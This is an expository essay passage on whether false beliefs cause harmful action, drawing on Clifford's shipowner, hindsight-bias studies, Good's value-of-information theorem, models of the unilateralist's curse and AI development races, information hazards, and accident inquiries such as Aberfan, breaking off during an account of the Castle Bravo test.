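# Do false beliefs cause harmful action? Evidence from the history of technology and risk

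## The claim and how it can be tested

Many people assume that false beliefs cause harm. Someone misjudges a danger and acts on the misjudgement, and other people get hurt. If that is right, better information should make technology safer. Accident inquiries, public health campaigns and arguments about how companies and governments should build artificial intelligence (AI) all rely on this assumption to some degree. The English mathematician William Kingdon Clifford presented a famous early treatment of it to the Metaphysical Society, a London discussion club, in 1876 and published it a year later. Bivona reports in *On W. K. Clifford and ‘The Ethics of Belief,’ 11 April 1876* that it drew sharp criticism from Matthew Arnold and, twenty years later, a reply from William James.

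### Clifford's shipowner

In *The Ethics of Belief*, Clifford imagines a shipowner about to send a ship full of emigrants to sea. He knows that the ship is old, was not especially well built, and has often needed repairs. Others have suggested that it may be unseaworthy. An overhaul would be expensive, so he reminds himself that the ship has returned safely from many voyages, trusts Providence to protect the families on board, and dismisses his suspicions about the builders. By the day it sails, he sincerely believes the ship is safe. It sinks in mid-ocean, and he collects the insurance.

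Clifford holds the shipowner guilty of the deaths because he had no right to his belief on the evidence in front of him. Even if the ship had been sound and had made this voyage and many others safely, Clifford says, that would lessen the owner's guilt "not one jot." He makes the same argument about agitators on an island who accuse a religious minority of stealing children. A commission clears the accused, and the agitators could easily have found the same evidence themselves. Clifford says that even if a still better inquiry later proved the accusation true, the agitators would be no more honourable than before.

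The variation shows that a false belief is different from an unwarranted belief, which is one held without adequate evidence. The owner's confidence is unwarranted in both versions, but false only in the version where the ship sinks. Two further owners, whom Clifford does not describe, illustrate other possibilities. One pays for the overhaul and hires a competent surveyor, but still loses the ship to a flaw that nobody could have found, so his belief was warranted but false. The other knows that the timbers are rotten, tells the passengers that the ship is sound, and waits for the insurer to pay. His own belief about the ship is accurate, but he has made an insincere claim, which is a statement that its speaker does not believe but finds useful.

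An observer on the quayside would find it hard to tell these men apart, because each gave assurances and each lost a ship. But only some of them acted on a false premise, meaning a false belief on which the actor's reason for acting depends. The liar caused his passengers to drown even though he understood the situation better than anyone.

Clifford's essay therefore gives less support to the everyday assumption than its reputation suggests. He was assigning blame, and his rule for blame deliberately ignores outcomes. He does make a causal claim in passing, when he writes of false beliefs and "the fatally wrong actions which they lead to", but he thinks credulity, the habit of believing without inquiry, does greater damage. That habit could plausibly lead to deaths. A shipowner who silences his doubts will be right about some ships by luck, but with a large enough fleet he should eventually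 send out one that sinks. Clifford's example is a thought experiment, so it can't show how often this happens.

### A weak claim and a strong one

The assumption has a weak and a strong version, which need separate treatment. The weak version is that some harms would not have happened if the actor had known the truth. The strong version is that belief accuracy generally lowers harm. Belief accuracy means how closely an actor's beliefs, including the probabilities he assigns, match the facts.

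A single well-documented case would establish the weak claim, and the history of technology probably contains one. Evidence against it would require researchers to examine the best candidates and find each time that the actor already knew the truth, that he learned it and carried on, or that the harm would have happened anyway. Modern writers often argue from such candidates. *Belief traps* (Scheffer, Borsboom and colleagues, 2022) warns that beliefs which survive counterevidence can have destructive consequences for individuals, nature and society, and its examples include the belief that rhinoceros horn is an aphrodisiac. But the poacher may not share that belief. He may only know that his customers do, in which case his own view of the market is accurate.

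The strong claim is much easier to refute. Because it includes the word "generally," an exception or two would not disprove it, but it would be false if informed actors did as much harm as misinformed ones in whole classes of decisions. That could happen because the harm is an externality, falling on people other than the decision-maker, as with Clifford's shipowner, who was insured and stayed ashore. It could also happen because knowledge makes careless or hostile actors more effective.

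It also matters whether a mistaken belief understates or overstates a danger. Someone who wrongly thinks a plant is poisonous loses a meal, but someone who wrongly thinks it is harmless may die. In *Negatively-Biased Credulity and the Cultural Evolution of Beliefs*, Fessler, Pisor and Navarrete argue on evolutionary grounds that how credulous a learner should be depends partly on the ratio between the harm of believing something false and the harm of disbelieving something true. When wrongly disbelieving does much more harm, a population with some exaggerated fears could fare better than a sceptical one that occasionally dismisses a real warning. Overstating a danger can also do damage if the frightened party attacks someone. The threshold model, in which a belief matters only when it changes whether someone acts, describes these possibilities more exactly.

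### Two links in the chain

A false belief causes harm only if it changes what the actor does and that action produces harm that would not otherwise have occurred. Clifford saw that a belief does not fully determine action. He considers the objection that people should judge the shipowner's action and leave his belief alone, and he grants that even a man who feels certain can still choose to have the ship examined. He replies that nobody who is already convinced, or who wants to be, investigates as fairly as a person in real doubt. This is a reasonable psychological conjecture, and it is compatible with false beliefs often failing to change what people do.

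Many studies establish only one of the two links. An epidemiologist who proves that a chemical causes cancer has shown that releasing it did harm, but not what the manufacturer believed. Work on the first link, from belief to action, often doesn't show that the action did harm. In *Political and Nonpolitical Belief Change Elicits Behavioral Change*, Vlasceanu, McMahon and colleagues (2023) asked 183 people how accurate they thought sixteen health statements were, half of them false, and let each person divide a $100 donation among campaigns that matched the statements. The participants then read which statements scientific evidence supported, rated all the statements again, and could redivide the money. People whose beliefs changed tended to shift their donations in the same direction, and in a mediation analysis the change in belief accounted for part of the evidence's effect on donations.

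A second experiment, with 393 participants, used politically charged statements and let people keep the money. Changes in belief were linked to changes in donations only among Democrats, on topics associated with their own party. Correcting a belief can therefore change conduct, at least when little is at stake and no party loyalty is involved. But the campaigns in the first experiment were fictitious, nobody carried out the donations, and none of its outcomes counts as harm, so the results bear only on the link from belief to action.

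In *Do Cultural Misbeliefs Cause Costly Behavior?*, Mercier and Altay (2022) raise a sharper doubt about that link. They distinguish intuitive beliefs, which feed freely into thought and action, from reflective beliefs, which people assert and defend but which have limited influence on the rest of what they do. They argue that most false beliefs that spread socially, such as rumours and conspiracy theories, are reflective and rarely cause costly behaviour directly. One reason they give is that different cultures justify similar behaviour with different false beliefs, which suggests that the behaviour comes first. Another is that believers usually fail to do what the belief would require if they took it at face value.

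Clifford's agitators fit the description fairly well. Someone who took it as fact that his neighbours were stealing children would presumably go and look for the children. The agitators published accusations and tried to ruin the careers of the accused, which people also do when they dislike a minority and want to justify it. Clifford does not say enough to show whether the agitators acted from belief or from dislike. However, Mercier and Altay's argument is about popular rumours, and it applies only partly to an engineer's estimate of whether a part will hold, because the engineer uses that estimate directly to decide what to do.

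### Three tests

The most obvious way to test whether a false belief caused a harmful action is to work out what the actor would have done with an accurate belief and the same aims, money and rivals. The accurate belief can be hard to specify. If Clifford's shipowner had been well informed, he still would not have known that his ship would sink. He would have known perhaps that it had a one in ten chance of sinking, and what an overhaul would cost. Assuming that he knew about the wreck in advance makes it far too easy to conclude that his false belief caused it. It is less clear whether knowing the odds would have stopped him. He wished the emigrants well and his doubts made him unhappy, which suggests that it might have, but the repair bill and the insurance gave him reasons to let the ship sail.

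The correction test relies less on imagination. Many actors eventually learn that they were wrong, and an observer can check whether their conduct then changes. If the shipowner sends the ship out again after a surveyor's report condemns her, his belief that she was seaworthy was not what kept her sailing. Clifford's island case could have provided such a test, since the commission published its findings, but he reports only how the other islanders came to regard the agitators, not whether the agitation stopped. The test can mislead in both directions. An actor who persists may have started because of the error and continued because of contracts, sunk costs or pride, so persistence after a late correction is weak evidence about why the actor started. An actor who stops may be responding to the scandal that came with the correction rather than to the new facts.

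A researcher can also compare the mistaken actor with others in a similar position who held accurate beliefs. Vlasceanu and colleagues cite a 1958 study in which 82 percent of people who thought themselves susceptible to tuberculosis and believed in early detection had a voluntary chest X-ray, compared with 21 percent of people without those beliefs. This difference does not isolate the effect of the beliefs, because the two groups may also have differed in income, access to a clinic or general anxiety about their health. Comparisons become persuasive when something unrelated to the actors determines who gets the information. Researchers can arrange this in a randomised trial, and it sometimes occurs in a natural experiment, where a real event happens to expose comparable groups to different conditions.

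### Traps in the evidence

Accident boards, including the one that examined the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, start from a disaster, as do most historians of technological failure. Selecting cases by their outcome can make false beliefs seem to have caused more harm than they did. Suppose a thousand owners each have an unsound ship, and one in ten of these ships will sink if it sails unrepaired. Nine hundred owners wrongly believe their ships are sound and a hundred know the truth, but all of them send their ships out unrepaired. A hundred ships sink, and an inquiry finds that ninety of them had mistaken owners. That share seems to implicate false belief, but the informed owners lost ships at the same rate.

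Now suppose that eighty of the informed owners make repairs that hold and the other twenty sail without repairs. The informed owners lose two ships out of a hundred, so knowledge has cut their losses by four fifths. The inquiry again finds that most of the wrecked ships, ninety out of ninety-two, had mistaken owners. Someone who read only the wreck files would see error behind 90 percent of disasters in the first world and 98 percent in the second, and could hardly guess that accuracy was useless in the first and very valuable in the second. Telling the two worlds apart requires records of the ships that came home and the ships that never left harbour, which few people compile.

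Hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an outcome more foreseeable once it is known, distorts judgments of individual cases. Fischhoff (2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a 1975 paper, gave students in Israel a 150-word account of an unfamiliar event, such as the British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group read only the account. Four other groups also read a sentence saying how the event ended, but each was given a different outcome, so three of them were told something false. All the students then estimated how probable each outcome had been, given the account. In one run, students who were told no outcome gave a British victory a probability of 33.8 percent, while those told that the British had won gave it 57.2 percent. Across six runs with four different events, students rated an outcome as more probable when they had been told it happened in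 all 24 comparisons, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

How the students judged the evidence also depended on who they thought had won. British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who thought the British had won rated this fact as highly relevant, while those who thought the Gurkhas had won gave it much less weight.

Some of this could be legitimate, as Fischhoff acknowledges, since an outcome is itself evidence about what was likely. Two further experiments suggest that this is not the whole explanation. When he told students to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, their estimates for it were still 9.2 points higher than those of students who did not know. When he asked them to guess the answers of other students who had not known, the difference was 8.7 points. Historians do much the same when they work out what someone believed before the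 outcome was known. An investigator who knows that the ship sank will tend to overestimate how clearly the owner's evidence pointed that way, and may conclude that his belief was unwarranted, or even that he lied, when his estimate was fair.

Hindsight bias is well known, but the size of the effect is less certain. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated the second experiment with 890 participants and found the bias. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, reports a fairly large average effect for their study, 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated the same experiment with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference, with a pooled estimate of only 0.12. The atlas also lists a second failed replication, from 2024, but the two may be one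 project reported twice, because both added the same questions about depressive symptoms. Rubin, in an essay on preregistration (publishing a study's plan before collecting the data), quotes Blank and colleagues (2026), who looked for hindsight bias in judgements of research results and concluded that its generality "has been overestimated".

By contrast, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), a retrospective by Fischhoff, the best-known researcher on the bias, reports the effect in a wide variety of experimental and real-world settings. It seems safest to treat the bias as real but of uncertain strength. Fischhoff adds that warning people about it has no discernible effect, but helping them reconstruct the earlier point of view might. This is a good reason to prefer documents that predate the outcome.

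Knowing the outcome distorts people's judgements of a decision's quality as well as their estimates of probability. They rate the same decision more favourably when it turns out well, so they would judge the shipowner leniently if his ship arrived, which Clifford refused to do. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated a 1988 experiment on this effect with 692 people, up from 20.

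Public statements are an unreliable guide to belief. When American politicians around 1960 warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, their warnings didn't establish what they privately thought, and the same goes for a company that calls its product safe. Private papers help, as does conduct that would be risky if the stated belief were false. A shipowner who puts his own family on board, for example, probably trusts the ship. Later testimony is weaker evidence than it looks, even from honest witnesses. Fischhoff describes a study in which people estimated the chances of various events before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. When later asked to recall their estimates, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they thought had happened, and lower ones to events they thought had not. Private papers have a limit too, since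 they wouldn't show that Clifford's shipowner was lying if he had persuaded himself by sailing day, as he had.

### Bloor's symmetry principle

The way historians explain beliefs can also lead to a wrong answer. Shapin (1995), a historian of science, recalled that a generation earlier almost all scholars accepted that sociology could explain scientific error but denied that it could explain genuine scientific knowledge. On that view, only mistaken beliefs need to be explained by causes such as money or prejudice, because the facts are enough to explain correct ones.

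The sociologist David Bloor rejected this division of labour in *Knowledge and Social Imagery* (1976). *Scientific Rationality and the "Even Stronger Program"* quotes his four requirements for a sociology of science. It should look for the causes of belief; be impartial, explaining both true and false beliefs; be symmetrical, so that "the same types of cause would explain, say, true and false beliefs"; and apply to sociology itself. Symmetry requires only the same types of cause, so a true belief and a false one can still have different histories.

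The principle makes it harder to blame harm on error. Suppose a historian explains the careless owner's confidence by the repair bill, and a careful owner's caution by the poor condition of his ship. Both ships were in poor condition, so a symmetrical account also has to explain why the careful owner inspected his. Perhaps his insurer demanded a survey, or he had cash to spare that year. If so, the repair bill could have caused both the careless owner's false belief and his decision to sail, without the belief causing the decision. Correcting the belief would then leave him under the same financial pressure, and he might find another way to reassure himself or sail even though he knew the risk.

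The principle does not establish that this happened in any given case, because it covers only how to explain beliefs, not their effects. A shipowner's false belief can have ordinary causes and still lead to a sinking, if the owner would have kept the ship in port on learning the truth.

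## When more accurate beliefs reduce harm, in theory

Whether the truth would have kept Clifford's shipowner in port depends on what he stood to gain and lose. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, has a general result about the value of the truth to someone in his position. In 1967 the British statistician I. J. Good published a short proof that free information never lowers a rational agent's expected utility, and raises it if there is any chance that the information will change the decision. An act's expected utility is the average value to the agent of its possible results, weighted by how probable the agent thinks each one is. In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms sets out the proof and finds earlier versions in L. J. Savage's work of 1954 and in two manuscript pages by Frank Ramsey from the 1920s. In the early 1950s the American statistician David Blackwell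 proved a companion result, that one source of information is at least as useful as another to every decision-maker exactly when the other is equivalent to the first with noise added.

Suppose an uninsured owner thinks there is a 20 percent chance that his ship is rotten. A voyage earns him 10 if the ship is sound, but if it is rotten it will sink and cost him 100. Sailing is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12 on average, so without more information he keeps the ship in port and earns nothing. If a reliable surveyor inspects it for free, he can sail only if it is sound. That plan is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average.

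The general proof works the same way. An owner who decides now must pick one act and accept its average result over everything the surveyor might find, while an owner who waits can pick the best act for each finding. He can't do worse on average by waiting, because he could still pick the act he would have chosen now, whatever the surveyor finds.

The proof assumes that inspecting the ship does not change it. Skyrms illustrates this condition with a film in which Costello makes sure that a match is dry by lighting it. The owner must also expect to revise his probabilities correctly and then choose the best act. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extended the result to evidence that leaves the agent less than certain. The result fails in Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, which values acts partly as signs of how the world is. Even where the result holds,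 it concerns what the agent can expect beforehand, so a well-informed owner can still lose a sound ship in a hurricane.

A more serious limit for understanding harm is that the theorem covers only the agent's own goals. If the owner is fully insured and earns 10 whether or not the ship arrives, he will sail whatever the surveyor finds. The inspection is then worth nothing to him, which is consistent with the theorem, and it doesn't protect the passengers.

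Now suppose that the shipowner's insurance pays more than a ship is worth. He has two ships and one load of emigrants, and he knows that one ship is rotten but not which. A rotten ship sinks on half its voyages. If he chooses blindly, the passengers have a one in four chance of drowning. If he can inspect the ships for free first, he always sends the rotten one, and the chance rises to one in two. The inspection raises his expected utility, as Good proved it would, but it doubles the danger to his passengers.

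### A threshold for action

Few people who impose risks on others hope for a disaster. More often, they would bear part of the harm themselves and give too little weight to the rest. In a simple model, an actor gains B by going ahead, and a disaster would cause a total loss of D, of which the actor would bear a share s. If the actor believes the probability of disaster is q, its own expected loss is q × s × D, so it goes ahead when q is below B/(sD). Society as a whole, counting the actor's gain, loses on average when the true probability p is above B/D. When some of the harm is an externality, s is less than one, so the actor tolerates more risk than society should.

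With B = 1, D = 100 and s = 0.1, the actor goes ahead whenever it believes the risk is below 10 percent, while society would want it to stop at 1 percent. The effect of correcting a mistaken belief then depends on where the true and believed risks fall relative to these two thresholds.

| True risk | Believed risk | Acts on the mistaken belief? | Acts on an accurate belief? | Effect of correction on society's expected result |
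|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1% | Yes | No | Avoids a loss of 19 |
| 5% | 0.1% | Yes | Yes | None: a loss of 4 either way |
| 5% | 12% | No | Yes | Causes a loss of 4 |
| 0.5% | 12% | No | Yes | Brings a gain of 0.5 |

If the true risk is 20 percent and the actor puts it at 0.1 percent, the error causes the act, as people usually assume false beliefs do, and correcting it prevents the harm. If the true risk is 5 percent, the actor's estimate is still wrong by a factor of fifty, but the error makes no difference because the actor would have gone ahead even knowing the true risk. An accident inquiry would find the far too low estimate in the files and probably blame it.

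An actor that believes a 5 percent risk is 12 percent may hold back because of its mistake, in which case correcting it leads the actor to go ahead and cause harm. Some randomised trials have found mistaken beliefs that protected people in a similar way. But if exaggerated fear stops a project whose true risk is only 0.5 percent, society loses a project worth having.

In this example, accurate beliefs lead to harmful acts whenever the true risk lies between 1 and 10 percent. The width of that range depends on s. If the actor bore the whole cost, the range would disappear, and correcting its beliefs could never make society worse off on average. If it bore a quarter, its threshold would be 4 percent, and it would hold back if it knew the risk was 5 percent. It would still go ahead if it believed the risk was 0.1 percent, so it would need both the larger share and the accurate belief. If it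 bore only a hundredth, it would go ahead at any risk short of certainty, so correcting its beliefs about the probability would not stop it.

An actor that bears a tenth of the harm would behave as society wants if it exaggerated every risk tenfold, because it would then go ahead only when the true risk was below 1 percent. The exaggerated fear would protect everyone else, whereas in the evolutionary argument of Fessler, Pisor and Navarrete it protects the people who hold it. Turning this into a policy would be hard, since nobody knows precisely what share of the harm an actor bears, and people who discover that officials have inflated a risk may stop listening to them.

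Accurate beliefs may help least with the largest disasters, because a company can't lose more than its assets, however much damage it does. Suppose a company has assets of 10. If the possible damage rises from 100 to 1,000, the company's share of the loss falls from a tenth to a hundredth. The probability of disaster above which the risk isn't worth taking falls from 1 percent to 0.1 percent for society, but stays at 10 percent for the company.

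Making a technology safer can also increase harm, even when everyone understands the improvement. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, an analysis of races between states for risky technologies, finds that when competitors are not yet deploying the riskiest technologies, risk compensation can weaken or reverse the benefit of making them safer. In a simple example from the threshold model, engineers cut a risk from 12 percent to 5 percent, and the actor always knows the true figure. At 12 percent it holds back and nobody is harmed, but at 5 percent it goes ahead and society loses 4 on average.

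### When the most optimistic actor decides

Actors who care about everyone equally can also do harm if any one of them can act alone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a hypothetical case in which each of twenty nations could cool the planet by releasing sulphate aerosols. Nineteen decide against it, but one concludes that the benefits outweigh the costs and cools the planet anyway.

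In their model, each of N actors estimates what an initiative is worth to everyone and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. Each estimate is the true value V plus a random error, and the actors' errors are independent. F(x) is the probability that an error is smaller than x. If V is negative, a single actor correctly holds back with probability F(−V), and all N hold back with probability F(−V)^N. The chance that at least one goes ahead is therefore 1 − F(−V)^N.

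Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution and the true value is one standard deviation below zero. A single actor goes ahead about 16 percent of the time. With five actors, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 58 percent, and with ten it is 82 percent.

Everyone in this model is unselfish and unbiased, and the average estimate gets closer to the truth as the group grows. But the highest estimate determines what happens, and it tends to rise further above the truth with each extra actor. Economists call the same effect in auctions the winner's curse, because the bidder who most overrates a painting or an oil field buys it.

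More accurate beliefs help a great deal here. If every actor's typical error were half as large, the chance that at least one of five would go ahead would fall from 58 percent to 11 percent. But 38 of these better-informed actors would be as dangerous as the original five, so a technology that becomes cheap enough for many people to use could bring the risk back even as people understand it better.

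Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier who imported a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859 and reportedly said that a few could do little harm. The rabbits multiplied and ruined large areas of farmland. Many other people could have introduced rabbits, but Bostrom and colleagues don't show that anyone else considered doing so and decided against it. Austin may have been the most optimistic of many people who considered it, or the only one.

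The obvious remedy is for actors to share their evidence before anyone acts. But this is often slow, and they may not know who the others are. If the dispute is about publishing a dangerous discovery, sharing the evidence may itself cause the harm. An actor who can't consult the others can still reason that his decision will matter only if everyone else judged the initiative to be worse than he did. He should therefore estimate its value on the assumption that his initial estimate is the highest.

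Bostrom and colleagues calculate how much caution this requires when true values average zero and both the values and the errors in estimating them have a standard deviation of one. If there are two actors, each should go ahead only if his estimate is above 0.54. If there are four, the threshold rises to 1.

The paper's remaining remedy, "comply in action, defy in thought," lets each actor keep his own opinion but leaves the decision to the law, a vote, or even an arbitrary member of the group, such as the tallest. In the five-actor example, letting the tallest decide would cut the chance of the harmful initiative from 58 percent to 16 percent, and a majority vote would cut it to about 3 percent, without making anyone's beliefs more accurate. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they suspended recombinant DNA research until they could discuss its safety together, which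 they did at the Asilomar conference the following February.

These numbers hold only if the actors' errors are independent. Experts who read the same reports and trained in the same places tend to make the same mistakes. If all five actors always make the same error, the chance that somebody goes ahead is only 16 percent, the same as for one actor, but a vote doesn't help because everyone votes the same way. Selection can make matters worse. Bostrom and colleagues note that some people could have acquired the means to act but didn't, because they judged the initiative harmful. Those who can still act may be mostly optimists, in which case a vote among them would be biased toward going ahead.

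The curse can also block good initiatives. Where every member of a group has a veto, as the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council do, the most pessimistic judge decides. Unilateral action also has a better historical reputation than one would expect from the model. Bostrom and colleagues concede that mavericks started much of what people now regard as progress, and that Daniel Ellsberg might never have leaked the Pentagon Papers if he had deferred to others who had his security clearance. They suggest that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that deference to authority may have held back too many initiatives in the past, but they don't offer a count of cases that could settle the matter. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a reply published on an online forum, takes up their concession about mavericks.

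### Races between rivals

In a race, what one actor learns can change what the others do. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, technical report 2013, journal article 2016) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, with every value equally likely. The team then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow it down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins.

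The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, the result is a disaster, which is equally bad for everyone. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. At e = 1, a team regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

Suppose two bitter rivals (enmity e = 1) know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by 0.8. The leader can choose a safety level of 0.8, because the trailing team could draw level only by giving up every precaution. The chance of disaster is then 20 percent. With a lead of 0.1, the leader can choose a safety level of only 0.1, and the chance of disaster rises to 90 percent. Lower enmity makes the trailing team less willing to risk disaster, so the leader's safety level is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1.

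Armstrong and colleagues compare this situation with one in which each team knows only its own capability, and another in which no team knows even that. The last is less strange than it sounds, since a laboratory may know its budget and staff without knowing how hard the problem is. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Maximum capability (μ) | Enmity (e) | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
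|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Complete ignorance is the safest condition in every row. A team that knows nothing about its chances has little reason to give up safety to improve them slightly. Once teams know their own capabilities, the weak ones skimp on safety.

Learning about rivals' capabilities can then raise or lower the risk. When teams know only their own capability, the winner is dangerous only if both teams are weak. When capabilities are public, two strong teams will also cut corners if they are close together. If capability matters much more than corner-cutting (a high μ), two weak teams are rarer than two closely matched ones, so public knowledge raises the risk. With less enmity, a smaller lead makes the leader feel secure, and public knowledge can lower the risk.

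In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. Two states compete, and a parameter called decisiveness sets how reliably better performance leads to victory. A state with a performance lead of 0.2 wins 55 percent of the time if decisiveness is 1 and 88 percent of the time if it is 10. As decisiveness rises without limit, the results approach those of Armstrong and colleagues. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because giving up a little safety then increases a state's chance of winning by more.

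Decisiveness also determines whether states should want to know each other's capabilities. In an example with high enmity, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge when decisiveness is above 6, and safer below that. States that discover a wide gap in capabilities compete less at any level of decisiveness. States that discover they are closely matched cut their precautions drastically if decisiveness is high, because small leads then settle the race. They have much less reason to do so if luck plays a large part.

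Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that research is more decisive near the end than in its early stages. If so, openness about progress would make a race safer early on and more dangerous later. They illustrate the model with cases such as the space race and South Africa's secret nuclear programme, but they chose the cases to fit the argument and judged the level of risk themselves, so these are a weak test. Experimenters have also studied how people behave in a laboratory race.

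None of this contradicts Good's theorem. A team that secretly learned its rival's capability could expect to gain by its own standards, because the rival would not react. But when all the teams learn each other's capabilities, and each knows that the others have done so, they all adjust to one another and can all end up worse off.

Both models compare knowledge with ignorance, rather than true beliefs with false ones. A team that doesn't know its rival's capability still knows the correct range and assigns the right probabilities to it. But we can use Armstrong and colleagues' rules to work out the effect of a mistaken race belief, meaning a mistaken belief that a rival is close or sprinting. Suppose the leader in the earlier example is ahead by 0.8 but believes its lead is only 0.1. It lowers its safety level to 0.1, still wins, and raises the chance of disaster from 20 percent to 90 percent.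 Correcting its belief before it chose a safety level would prevent that increase.

Now suppose the lead is 0.1 but the leader believes it is 0.8. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, and a rival that knows about the mistake can win with a level just below 0.7. The chance of disaster is then about 30 percent. If the leader learned the truth, that chance would rise to 90 percent. As in the threshold model, the direction of the error matters. Overestimating a rival's progress made the race more dangerous, while underestimating it made the race safer.

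Reducing the stakes can also help when beliefs are already accurate. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) extends the same model by having every firm promise to give away part of the prize if it wins. If two firms each pledge half to causes they value as much as their own profits, the effective enmity between them halves. When μ is 1 and capabilities are public, that would cut the chance of disaster from 67 percent to 42 percent. Probably few firms value good causes that highly, and the effect shrinks if they don't. It also depends on every firm signing and the winner keeping its word.

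### True information that enables harm

Unlike knowing how dangerous something is, knowing how to do it gives people options they did not have before. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. A general idea can also be hazardous if it reaches a capable developer. So can the news that somebody has succeeded, since once a working nuclear bomb exists, everyone else knows the attempt is worth making. Even published facts can become more dangerous when experts draw attention to them. If a government concentrates its public planning on viral attacks, an attacker may conclude that viruses are the most promising weapon.

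Good's theorem also applies to attackers, so free information never lowers their expected utility. In the threshold model, a disaster was bad for the actor, so a high enough estimate of its probability would usually stop him. A terrorist wants the disaster, so learning that a weapon is likely to work encourages him, and a false belief that it will fail protects his intended victims.

Information can also do harm when nobody wants a disaster. Bostrom describes a country that has much better weapons than its enemies. If it invents even more destructive ones, it gains little security, and the designs may leak until both sides have them. He also points out that insurance depends on shared ignorance. If everyone knew who would fall ill, the healthy would not buy cover and the sick could not get it. Cooperation can fail for a similar reason. Two people who trade favours indefinitely have a reason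 to keep their word, but if they learn which exchange will be the last, each has a reason to cheat in it, and then in the one before.

Bostrom set out to catalogue information hazards, so he did not estimate how common they are or weigh them against the benefits of knowledge. The same pathogen sequence may help both an attacker and a vaccine developer, and the definition of an information hazard does not determine which gains more.

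One of his categories, the de-biasing hazard, covers harm from correcting a useful mistake. Inventors and entrepreneurs may overestimate their chances of success, and society may benefit because they would otherwise not try. Suppose an invention costs its inventor 1 to develop and, if it succeeds, is worth 100 to society, including 10 to him. He gains on average only if his chance of success is above 10 percent, but society gains on average if it is above 1 percent. If the true chance is 5 percent, an inventor who believes it is 20 percent will try, to society's benefit on average, but he would not try if he knew the true chance. His optimism may be less useful if it also makes him underestimate the chance that the invention will hurt someone.

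## Accident investigations

Accident inquiries contain the most detailed records of people underestimating danger. Investigators can compel witnesses to testify and can collect internal memos, so they can often establish what each person believed shortly before a disaster. In the 1970s the British sociologist Barry Turner began using inquiry reports as data. In a 1976 article he analysed three disasters: the slide of coal waste at Aberfan in Wales (1966), which killed 144 people, most of them schoolchildren; a collision between an express train and a heavy road transporter at Hixon in Staffordshire (1968); and a fire at the Summerland leisure centre on the Isle of Man (1973). His book *Man-Made Disasters* (1978) drew on British inquiries from an eleven-year period.

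The retrospective *Barry Turner* sets out a common sequence that Turner found in disasters. At first, people share beliefs about hazards and take precautions to match. During an incubation period, which often lasts years, events that contradict those beliefs accumulate, but nobody notices them or understands what they mean. An incident eventually exposes the weakness, and the disaster begins. Rescuers improvise, and in the last stage an inquiry leads people to revise their beliefs and precautions.

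A tip of mine waste 500 feet above the village of Aberfan began to slide at 9.15 on a school morning (McLean 2009, *Lessons from the Aberfan disaster and its aftermath*). The National Coal Board, the state body that ran the mine, had not recognised that tips could flow downhill and kill people. But almost a hundred pages of the tribunal's report covered earlier slides, according to an American Geophysical Union blog (AGU 2016). In 1939 a tip about five miles away had slid after heavy rain.

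Turner's incubation periods offer plenty of evidence that false beliefs cause harm, but he also found other problems in them. Organisations dismissed complaints from outsiders, broke safety rules that they did not know about or thought out of date, and left the relevant facts scattered among people who never compared them. In such cases somebody may know the truth without being able to act on it. Turner added that powerful groups can decide which dangers count as hazards. This matters most when the harm falls on people outside those groups, as it did on the children below the tip.

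Turner also gave little weight to the mistake that sets off a disaster. One person's error rarely does so much damage without time and the unwitting help of a large organisation. If many faults have already built up, correcting that last mistake may only postpone the disaster. Correcting the assumption that let the faults build up would do more to prevent it, but organisations cannot question all their assumptions at once. He suggested that they coordinate partly by getting their decision-makers to agree that "they will all neglect the same kinds of consideration".

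### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Its fuel was a lithium compound in which about 40 percent of the lithium was the isotope lithium-6 and the rest was lithium-7. A neutron that strikes lithium-6 produces tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses readily and releases a great deal of energy. The designers expected lithium-7 to contribute much less to the explosion. But fast neutrons also break up lithium-7, producing tritium and freeing another neutron, and these reactions added far more energy than the designers had allowed for.

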